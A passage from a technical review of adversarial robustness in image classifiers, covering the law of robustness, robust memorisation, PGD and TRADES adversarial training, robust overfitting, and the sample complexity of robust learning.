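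Wu and colleagues call this a "curse of big data" and suggest that removing training data or adding extra input dimensions may help robustness. The effect is negligible for images. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, and with the theorem's constants the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.0013. Even in ten dimensions, the bound reaches 1 only with more than 10²⁹ samples. In the other direction, Wu and colleagues prove that any learning method that returns functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant above 1/2 needs a number of samples exponential in d to reach a good test error on some distribution.

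### Classification

Squared error suits regression better than classification. Bubeck and Sellke also give a version for any bounded loss that changes no faster than the output. Santanu Das, Jatin Batra and Piyush Srivastava extended the law in 2025 to Bregman divergences, a family that covers common classification losses, as More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, note. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ and measures how far φ lies above its tangent:

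φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f).

With φ(t) = t² this is the squared error. With φ(t) = t·ln t + (1 − t)·ln(1 − t) and labels 0 and 1, it is the cross-entropy loss, which most image classifiers minimise. The average label is the best prediction for every loss in the family, so the idea of fitting below the noise level still makes sense.

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers. A classifier that outputs only −1 or +1 jumps at the boundary between the classes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the classifier takes the sign of a continuous score, multiplying that score by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times larger without changing any answers. Von Berg and colleagues instead use class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer.

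The proof covers a finite class of M classifiers, with log M in place of the parameter count p, and assumes log M ≥ n. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and that no classifier in the class has a true error rate below some R* > 0. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is clearly below R* then has a class stability of at most order √(log M/(nd)), which is order 1/√d if log M is close to n. Stability that doesn't shrink with d therefore requires about nd parameters. The law also covers networks with low-precision weights and networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

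The proof reduces the problem to smooth functions. Moving x changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved, so by isoperimetry almost all inputs are at least S/2 from the boundary. On these inputs the classifier behaves like a function with Lipschitz constant 4/S, since its output changes by 2 over a distance of at least S/2. The method of Bubeck and Sellke then applies.

A classifier can have high class stability without memorising its training data robustly. On a single isoperimetric distribution, the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, stays within about √(c/d) of its mean. If both classes have substantial probability, the mean must be close to zero, so S is of order √(c/d) however many parameters the network has. For example, a hemisphere in 3,072 dimensions has a class stability of about 0.014. S can be much higher only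 if one class covers almost none of the distribution, as when the classifier outputs +1 everywhere except in tiny regions around the training points labelled −1. Those training points may lie right next to the boundary. Data in which each class forms its own cluster avoid this problem, and von Berg and colleagues state, without giving details, that their results extend to mixtures.

The result for infinite classes uses a stricter measure, the average absolute value of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. This quotient is never larger than S and doesn't change when the score is multiplied by a constant. It satisfies a bound of the same order, with p in place of log M.

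Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate S, they attacked each input at increasing radii until the network's answer changed. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did, while the usual weight norms did not follow test accuracy. The pattern also appeared in networks with threshold neurons on MNIST.

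These results are compatible with the law but hardly test it, because the law gives only an upper limit on stability and doesn't predict that wider networks will come closer to that limit. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, stability rose with width when the variance was small. At larger variances, where isoperimetry holds only with a large c, stability fell again for the widest networks.

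### Robust test error

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem", and More and colleagues study it for squared error. Their robust loss at radius μ is the largest squared error at any point within distance μ of an input.

Moving an input by μ changes the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lμ. If the ordinary training error is at most σ² − γ, the robust training loss is therefore at most (√(σ² − γ) + Lμ)². The robust test loss is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise in new labels. The robust generalisation gap, measured here in squared error, is thus at least

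σ² − (√(σ² − γ) + Lμ)².

If 3.3% of the labels are flipped, the fit is exact and Lμ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.128 − 0.01 = 0.118. With no attack, the same formula gives 0.128. The guaranteed gap therefore comes from the label noise and shrinks as the attack radius grows, so it doesn't show that an attack makes generalisation harder.

More and colleagues then turn the gap into a lower bound on L. For the class of all L-Lipschitz functions, they again obtain a bound of order n^(1/d). When they restrict the class to functions with a small robust loss, the bound depends on μ and, for a fixed radius, stops growing with n at a level of order 1/μ. They conclude that the order changes at this local scale. But every function they consider also meets the conditions of Wu and colleagues' second theorem, so its Lipschitz constant is still at least of order n^(1/d). The dependence on the radius is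 a property of the new bound, which is the weaker of the two for large n. The new bound does not apply to CIFAR-10, because it requires n^(1/d) to exceed a constant that is well above 1 in the proof. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, but Li and colleagues connect network size to robust test error with a bound that is exponential in the dimension.

### Why small robust memorisers do not break the law

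At very small radii, the network of Kim and colleagues robustly memorises N points with about √N parameters, while a smooth fit to noisy labels needs about Nd. The two results are compatible because robustness at a small radius does not require a smooth function. A Lipschitz constant of 1/μ is enough to guarantee robustness at radius μ, and with L = 1/μ the law gives only p ≥ Ndμ², up to constants. For CIFAR-10 and μ = 10⁻⁶, on data at unit scale, this bound is about 0.00015 parameters, so it does not restrict the size of the network.

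Kim and colleagues' network is very steep. For CIFAR-10, the scaling in its first layer and the ramps that follow give a slope of about 4 × 10⁷/ε inside the network, where ε is half the separation. The ramps lie outside the balls, but they count towards the global Lipschitz constant.

Both results apply to noisy labels, since a network that can memorise any labels can also memorise noisy ones. The law's assumption of label noise matters more for networks trained on clean data. If the true labels follow a smooth rule that a small network can compute, the law doesn't rule out a smooth fit by that network.

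Long weights explain another part of the difference. The proof of the law counts functions, so the bound depends on the total number of bits in the parameters. A memoriser with √N weights of √N bits each has about N bits in total. The law then requires a Lipschitz constant of order √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than the value it would require for √N short weights.

The same counting argument raises the lower bound for robust memorisation when ρ is close to 1. In that case, the networks must be able to shatter about Nd/2 points, which takes only about √(Nd) parameters if each weight can have many bits. With 32-bit weights, p parameters give at most 2^(32p) networks, which can shatter at most 32p points. So p must be at least about Nd/64, or 2.4 million for CIFAR-10.

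For radii in between, the best known robust memorisers have about Ndρ² nonzero parameters, the same order as a smooth fit with Lipschitz constant 1/ρ on data at unit scale. Both constructions project the data to about ρ²d dimensions and store every projected point. The law shows that smooth fits to noisy isoperimetric data need this many parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Robust memorisers might need fewer if they are steep between the balls, but this is still an open question.

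## What networks do when trained to fit their data under attack

The proofs in the earlier sections specify the weights of robust memorisers directly. In practice, people choose an architecture and train it, which can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Training can also succeed on the training images but leave the network less robust on new ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

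min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ μ of ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

Here f_θ(x) gives a probability for each class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst input in the ball around x_i, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the worst loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every training point, the correct label has probability above one half throughout every ball, so the network robustly memorises the training set.

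For a large network, computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −μ, μ).

Each PGD step moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then limits the total change to at most μ. On CIFAR-10, experimenters typically take ten steps of α = 2/255 at radius μ = 8/255. One ordinary training step on the perturbed images then updates the weights. Like any attack, PGD may miss the worst input and so underestimate the robust error.

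A variant called TRADES, from 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ μ of KL(f_θ(x_i) ‖ f_θ(x_i + δ)).

The first part penalises wrong labels on the unperturbed image. The second penalises any change in the output probabilities within the ball, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The constant β sets the balance between them.

### Random labels under attack

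Plain training can fit random labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested whether adversarial training can too. They trained a 28-layer convolutional network (a Wide ResNet) on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack of radius 8/255, using either the true labels or a random label for every training image. With true labels, both PGD training and TRADES (with β = 6) reached almost 100% training accuracy under attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.80% on the unperturbed training images and 99.55% under attack.

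A robust fit was possible in principle, because ρ is 0.50 at this radius in the random labelling of CIFAR-10 that Yang and colleagues measured. The Wide ResNet has about 36 million parameters, far fewer than the 1.2 billion nonzero parameters in the running-maximum network of Yu and colleagues, but photographs may be easier to fit than the worst case, even with random labels.

The difference between the two methods also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures (DenseNet-121 and deep layer aggregation), and for ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, ρ on SVHN with random labels is above 5, so an exact robust fit is impossible, which may explain the shortfall.

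The same measurements help to interpret the results at larger radii. TRADES could still fit random labels on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where the closest two balls in Yang and colleagues' labelling just touch. At 32/255, neither method came near 100%, and training fell short of 100% even with true labels. Half the separation of CIFAR-10 with true labels is only 27/255, so at 32/255 some balls with different labels overlap and an exact fit is impossible. Dong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to optimisation, but the minimum distance doesn't show how many images the overlap affects, so we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall is due to training.

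Dong and colleagues also repeated the TRADES runs with common regularisers: data augmentation (random crops and flips), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). The table gives the training accuracy under attack.

| Regulariser | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
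| Augmentation | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 81.57% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

They conclude that regularisers do not significantly affect the network's ability to memorise. This is true of the unperturbed images, where accuracy stayed above 99% in every run, but accuracy under attack fell by as much as 30 points with random labels. Augmentation makes the task harder because the network has to fit a ball around every crop and flip of an image.

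### Why one method converged and the other did not

Dong and colleagues first tried to make PGD training converge on random labels by changing its settings. Larger networks, other optimisers, different learning rates and a single-step attack did not help. Training converged only when they reduced the perturbation radius to 1/255, and it still failed to converge at 2/255 or above.

They trace the failure to unstable gradients. As the weights change, the worst perturbation can jump to a different part of the ball, and the gradient then jumps with it. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss on the unperturbed image with respect to the weights, and g_adv(θ) the gradient at the worst input in the ball. If moving an input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Kr, then

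‖g_adv(θ₁) − g_adv(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖ + 2μK.

When θ₁ and θ₂ are almost equal, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the second remains. This upper bound allows jumps but doesn't prove that they happen, and a bound of the same form holds for TRADES under a similar assumption. The evidence for instability is therefore empirical. Dong and colleagues moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction and recomputed the attack. The gradient of the PGD loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of the TRADES loss and the ordinary loss changed smoothly. During PGD training, the gradients for the same images also pointed in less similar directions from one epoch (one pass through the training set) to the next.

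TRADES avoids the problem because its first term dominates early in training. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on the unperturbed images rose while accuracy under attack did not, so the network memorised the points before it memorised the balls around them.

To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues trained on the loss

(1 − γ) · (loss on the unperturbed image) + γ · (loss under attack)

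and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training on random labels now converged, even though the final objective was the same one on which PGD training had failed. Weights that fit the random labels under attack therefore existed, and PGD training from a random start did not find them. Yu and colleagues' NP-hardness result isn't needed to explain this failure, since a gentler schedule was enough to overcome it.

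### Complexity measures and the generalisation gap

A network that has fitted random labels cannot predict new ones. Without regularisers, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 99.4 points for random labels and 62.2 points for true labels. A useful measure of a network's complexity should therefore be higher after training on random labels than after training on true labels.

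Dong and colleagues compared four measures across networks trained with different regularisers:

- the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant;
- the sum of the ℓ1 norms of the weights;
- the curvature of the loss as the input changes;
- the flatness of the loss as the weights change.

They divided the first two measures by the margin of the network's output, so that rescaling the output wouldn't affect them. The first three measures failed the test because some networks trained on random labels had lower values than networks trained on true labels. Flatness followed the gap more reliably. The failure of the spectral norms means that their product is a poor way to predict robust generalisation. It doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law, which concerns the actual Lipschitz constant, because the product can be far larger than that constant.

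### Robust overfitting

With true labels and no regularisers, the TRADES network reached 99.65% accuracy under attack on training images but only 37.47% on test images. In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually improves or holds steady if training continues after a network has fitted its training set. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that in adversarial training, longer training can lower test accuracy under attack.

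Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD attacks of radius 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The test error under attack reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the training error under attack kept falling. The error on unperturbed test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the loss of robustness could not be detected from ordinary test accuracy. They called this robust overfitting and found it on other datasets as well.

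| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from further training of a published model, the final error varied by almost 9 points, and the error on unperturbed images also rose sharply. For ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255 on CIFAR-10, the increase was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

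Reducing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent robust overfitting, and it made the best result worse. Wider networks had lower robust error on new images, both at their best and at the end of training, but at every width that Rice and colleagues tried, the final error was still higher than the best.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the right time. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation and kept the weights that performed best on them. They also tuned several standard methods for reducing overfitting and compared them with early stopping on a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18.

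| Method | Lowest test error under attack | Error of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| 500,000 extra images with predicted labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Early stopping uses validation images to select the final model. None of the other methods beat this model at the end of training. Extra images clearly helped only when combined with early stopping, because the error fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch.

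The comparison also changed how researchers judged newer training methods, because much of the apparent progress since PGD training had come from stopping at a better time. The TRADES paper had reported a test error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack, using a network from early in training. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point and got 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Both 42.3% and 43.2% are slightly optimistic because the best epoch was chosen on the test set, but the validation experiment suggests that this matters little.

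### Competing explanations

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorising hard examples. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a few may have the wrong label. Standard adversarial training still pushes the network to give the assigned label a probability of 1 throughout the ball around each image. After the learning rate falls, the network begins to fit these hard images, which lowers its accuracy on test images under attack.

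Two observations support this account. Dong and colleagues saw no robust overfitting at small radii, where the balls stay further from the boundary. They also found that the same images were hard for different networks. Rankings of the training images by loss under attack had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 between two separately trained networks, where 1 means identical order, and 0.78 between two different architectures. These correlations show that difficulty depends largely on the image, but they don't prove that fitting the hard ones causes the later decline.

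One remedy keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from that average, which discourages overconfidence. When a ResNet-18 was trained with plain PGD, its test accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 52.6% at the best epoch to 44.9% at the last. With the penalty, it fell only from 55.8% to 54.8%. A method that trains two networks and has each filter out suspect examples for the other lost 0.8 points, but its best accuracy was only 51.3%. Discarding hard examples may therefore prevent overfitting but also remove useful data.

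Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss function instead. An attacker wants a misclassification, but PGD maximises cross-entropy, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and eight other wrong classes 0.10 each. The network is still right, and its loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and misses the error.

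Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the difference between the score of j and the score of the correct class, then picks the class with the largest difference. If the maximisation is exact, this difference is positive if and only if a misclassification exists. Training still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen input, so attacker and defender optimise different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum. For CIFAR-10, the attack must try nine wrong classes per image.

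On a ResNet-18, standard training fell from 46.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best epoch to 39.9% at the last, while the ten-step version of their method fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Their method removed most of the decline but did not improve on early stopping. The size of the effect is uncertain, because standard training fell only from 44.4% to 42.6% under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and is usually stronger. The final network should not have higher accuracy under the stronger attack (42.6%) than under the weaker one (39.9%). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in 2025, presents the same work in a chapter, so it is not an independent replication.

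A flawed attack can explain why training produces too little robustness, but it is less clear why it would make test robustness fall over time while error on the training images under the same attack keeps falling. Rice and colleagues had already argued that robust overfitting concerns generalisation rather than the strength of the attack.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account, based on the stability of training. Possible jumps in the gradient add a term to a bound on the generalisation gap, and this term grows with the radius and the number of training steps. The bound is consistent with robust overfitting but does not show that it must occur. It also doesn't explain why the decline on CIFAR-10 starts just after a cut in the learning rate. That timing fits the memorisation account better, because the smaller steps let a network fit details it previously missed.

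The remedies don't establish what causes robust overfitting. The running-average penalty nearly removed it while the attacker still used cross-entropy, and the non-zero-sum method did the same while the training targets were still set to a probability of 1. Neither suspected cause, then, always produces the full effect on its own. The influence of the radius doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a larger ball contains more ambiguous inputs, leaves more room for a misdirected attack and allows larger jumps in the gradient.

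### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports robust overfitting in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radii from 2/255 to 8/255. The overfitting was mildest at 2/255 but still occurred, which qualifies Dong and colleagues' finding for small radii.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images on ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD and with TRADES. Some images withstood a 20-step attack at the best epoch but not at the last, although the network still classified them correctly without an attack. The paper attributes this to the network fitting noise in the training images, which brings the decision boundary closer to test images. In this form of the memorisation account, the labels can all be correct.

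Newer methods can reduce the decline to less than a percentage point. *DDG*, the single-step training method in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), had 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at its best epoch and 59.7% at the last. Choosing the epoch by validation is still common, however. The benchmark protocol in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attacks a validation set after every epoch and keeps the best weights. Comparisons that follow this protocol measure peak robustness and can hide any later decline.

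A network can fit its training set under attack and still be robust on test data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on 2 to 22 synthetic examples. Test accuracy under attack became high once the number of examples times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio passed a threshold, so a network would need four times as many examples if the signal-to-noise ratio were halved. The experiment is very small, but it suggests that the harm from memorisation depends on the data as well as the training method.

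### How the attack affects measured robustness

Training against a weak attack can produce a network that withstands only that attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, so it needs much less computation than PGD. *SORA* (2026) describes how, during FGSM training, accuracy under multi-step attacks can drop to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it can be detected on the training set by testing with a stronger attack.

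In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the final FGSM-trained network had 94.2% test accuracy under FGSM, 1.5% under ten-step PGD and 0.0% under APGD. It classified only 75.4% of unperturbed test images correctly, so the FGSM perturbations made the images easier for it to classify. This collapse under stronger attacks, called catastrophic overfitting, is still a problem. The single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* avoided it in only about half of its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the method avoided it in all four runs and averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

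Ten-step PGD can also overestimate robustness. Dong and colleagues' best TRADES network on SVHN had 59.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 40.4% under AutoAttack. Their best PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 had 52.6% and 47.7% accuracy under the same two attacks.

The same uncertainty applies to the random-label experiment. The network reached 99.55% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so it withstood that attack on almost every training image. Exact verification methods can prove that a trained network classifies every point in a ball correctly, but Rice and colleagues note that these methods do not always scale to large convolutional networks.

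Agreement between strong attacks is weaker evidence. Robey and colleagues tested nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, and on all nine, accuracy under their attack was within 0.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The measured robustness of these networks, between 63% and 71%, therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the choice between the two attacks, although both could miss the same errors.

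## How many more samples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether networks that fit attacked CIFAR-10 training images do poorly on attacked test images because 50,000 training images are too few. Their wide residual network correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unperturbed ones. They then studied two simple models of data in which they could calculate the sample complexity, the number of training samples a learner needs to reach a given test error with high probability.

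### Two overlapping Gaussians

The first model has two equally likely classes with labels +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 scatter around an unknown vector θ* of length √d, and inputs of class −1 around −θ*. Each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The entries of θ* have a typical size of 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), and d^(1/4) is about 7.4 for d = 3,072. With noise this large, a classifier can predict the class well only by combining many coordinates.

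A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results,

w = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i,

then uses the sign of w · x as the label of a new input x. The vector w equals θ* plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate, so its length is about √(d(1 + σ²/n)). Divided by this length, the score y(w · x) of a new input is normal with standard deviation σ and a mean of about

√d · √(n/(n + σ²)).

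The learner is right when the score is positive. With one sample and σ = d^(1/4)/2 ≈ 3.7, the mean score is 14.4, almost four standard deviations above zero, so the test error is below one in 10,000.

If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to μ, the worst attack moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by μ times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the length of w. If the entries of θ* are normal, the drop is about 0.8μ√d. It is of order √d because the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, whereas random noise mostly cancels across coordinates and shifts the score by only about σ, which is of order d^(1/4).

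The mean score stays positive only if √(n/(n + σ²)) is greater than 0.8μ. For small μ, n must therefore exceed about 0.64μ²σ², which is of order μ²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove a matching upper bound. When σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the averaging learner has a robust test error of at most 1% with one sample for μ up to d^(−1/4)/4, and with order μ²√d samples for μ up to 1/4.

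The table applies the formulas above to d = 3,072 and σ = 3.7. It includes a radius of 0.5, which the theorem does not cover.

| Training samples | Ordinary test error | Robust test error, μ = 0.25 | Robust test error, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 19% | 98% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 0.05% | 37% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 4.2% |
| 7 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

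If w were equal to θ*, the mean score at μ = 0.5 would be nine standard deviations above zero even after the attack. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one sample is not enough to find it. A classifier can also fit the training points robustly, because two points with different labels are typically about 20 apart in ℓ∞ distance, which makes the ratio ρ only about 0.05 at μ = 0.5.

### A lower bound for every learner

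A cleverer learner might need fewer samples than the averaging one. Schmidt and colleagues show that the possible saving is at most a logarithmic factor, up to constants. They draw the entries of θ* from a standard normal distribution and let the learner be any function from n samples to a classifier. The proof has three steps:

- Given the training data, the remaining uncertainty about θ* is normal. Its mean is m = Σ y_i x_i / (n + σ²), and its variance is σ²/(n + σ²) in each coordinate.
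- To anyone who knows only the training data, a new input of class y is therefore normal around y·m, with the same variance for both classes.
- If no entry of m exceeds μ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract y·m from the input. Both classes then have the same distribution around the origin, and every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The entries of m have variance n/(n + σ²), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

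n ≤ μ²σ² / (8 ln d).

When σ is of order d^(1/4), the right-hand side is of order μ²√d/ln d. The bound applies to networks of any size and to learners with unlimited computing power. The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier, because m depends only on the training data. The same perturbation works on every input of a class and against every classifier. Similarly, adversarial examples for one real network often fool another.

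### The scaling at d = 3,072

For CIFAR-10's dimension, √d is about 55 and √d/ln d is about 7. Images of 64 × 64 pixels have four times as many dimensions, which doubles √d. These figures describe how the requirement grows, not how many samples are needed, because both bounds contain unoptimised constants. For σ = d^(1/4)/32 and μ = 1/4, the proofs give an upper bound of 222 samples and a lower bound of 0.00005, which would reach one sample only at about 10¹³ dimensions.

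The model also starts from a task that takes only one sample to learn. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rescale it so that n₀ samples give an ordinary test error of at most one third. Robust learning then takes about

n₀ · μ² · √(d/n₀)

samples, up to constants and logarithms. This exceeds n₀ only if d is greater than n₀/μ⁴. For d = 3,072 and μ = 1/4, n₀ would have to be below 12, and classifying photographs into ten classes surely takes more samples than that. The theorem proves that a gap can exist, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap on CIFAR-10.

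Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that real images could be easier because the noise may be smaller than in the model and because a learner may have prior knowledge of θ*. The lower bound averages over all directions of θ*, so it does not rule out a learner that does well only on the directions that occur in practice. A convolutional network has some prior knowledge built in, since it treats all parts of an image alike.

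### Binary features and a threshold

In the second model, the coordinates of each input and the entries of the unknown vector θ* are all +1 or −1. In an input of class y, each coordinate independently equals y times the corresponding entry of θ* with probability 1/2 + τ, and has the opposite sign otherwise.

One sample is again enough for ordinary accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). At d = 3,072 and τ = d^(−1/4) ≈ 0.134, each coordinate points to the right class 63% of the time. Two inputs of the same class agree in about 1,647 coordinates on average, compared with 1,536 for unrelated inputs. The difference is four standard deviations, so comparing a new input with a single training example almost always gives the right label.

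Linear classifiers lose this advantage under attack. An attacker can lower the score w · x by μ times the sum of the absolute weights, while the average score is at most 2τ times that sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when μ exceeds 3τ (0.40 in the example), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, no matter how many samples it learns from. For smaller radii of order τ, a linear classifier needs at least on the order of √d/ln d samples to do clearly better than chance.

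A simple non-linear step before classification removes the problem by replacing each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. An attack with μ below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so this step restores the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the ordinary error, and one sample is enough. The values +1 and −1 are 2 apart, so the method covers every ratio ρ below 1. A ReLU network needs only two neurons per coordinate for this step, because a steep ramp between −(1 − μ) and 1 − μ can replace the jump from −1 to +1.

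One sample is enough for ordinary accuracy in both models, so the number of samples needed for ordinary accuracy does not determine the number needed for robustness. In the Gaussian model, the distribution makes the extra samples necessary whatever network is used, while in the binary model they are needed because the learner is restricted to linear classifiers.

MNIST images are almost black and white, so they resemble the binary model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed threshold filters, and the network then needed far fewer samples for the same robust accuracy. At μ = 0.1, this change alone brought it close to the best robustness published at the time. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not binary.

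### Training-set size on real images

Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of sample size directly by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and all subsets were balanced across classes. They trained with PGD at several radii, tested with a 20-step PGD attack, and recorded the best result for each subset and test radius.

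On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. This comparison alone doesn't prove a difference in sample complexity, because accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy and might level off lower even with unlimited data. The results on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, are better evidence. Ordinary accuracy levelled off while accuracy under attack was still rising, so the additional images helped mainly with robustness.

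### Separated classes

The two Gaussian classes overlap, but Yang and colleagues found clear gaps between the classes of real image datasets. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that the number of samples needed then depends on how wide the gap is relative to the robustness radius. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes and every input is at least μ from it. If the required robustness radius is also μ, a learner may need order d/β samples to reach a robust error of β, on distributions where ordinary accuracy is easier to reach. This holds for every ℓp norm. At d = 3,072 and β = 1%, d/β is about 307,000, again ignoring the constant factor.

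If every input is at least μ + γ from the hyperplane, for some extra margin γ, the number of samples needed has an upper bound that does not depend on d. The extra margin means that a range of hyperplanes will work, as in the classical theory of the perceptron and the support vector machine, whereas without it the learner has to find the right hyperplane almost exactly. Similarly, the lower bounds on the number of parameters for robust memorisation were strongest for balls that nearly touch.

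These results cover only linear classifiers, but they show that high dimension alone does not make robust learning require many more samples, and that sample bounds should include the amount of separation assumed.

### Unlabelled images

Robustness needs more inputs, but not all of them need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. A network fails at x if it misclassifies x, or if it classifies x correctly but its prediction changes somewhere in the ball around x. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the probability that the prediction changes within the ball. Checking for a change requires no label, and neither does computing the second term of the TRADES loss.

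Carmon and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs can close the gap in the Gaussian model. Their method, self-training, learns a classifier from n₀ labelled samples, uses it to label the remaining inputs, and averages these inputs multiplied by their predicted labels. If the first classifier is right two thirds of the time, the average is θ*/3 plus noise. Wrong labels shorten the average without turning it away from θ*, and more inputs reduce the noise. Because the signal is a third as strong, the learner needs about nine times as many inputs for the same precision. The proof allows for less favourable cases and uses 72 times as many inputs as the corresponding theorem for labelled data. Both factors are constants, so the number of inputs needed stays of the same order, while the number of labels needed falls to n₀.

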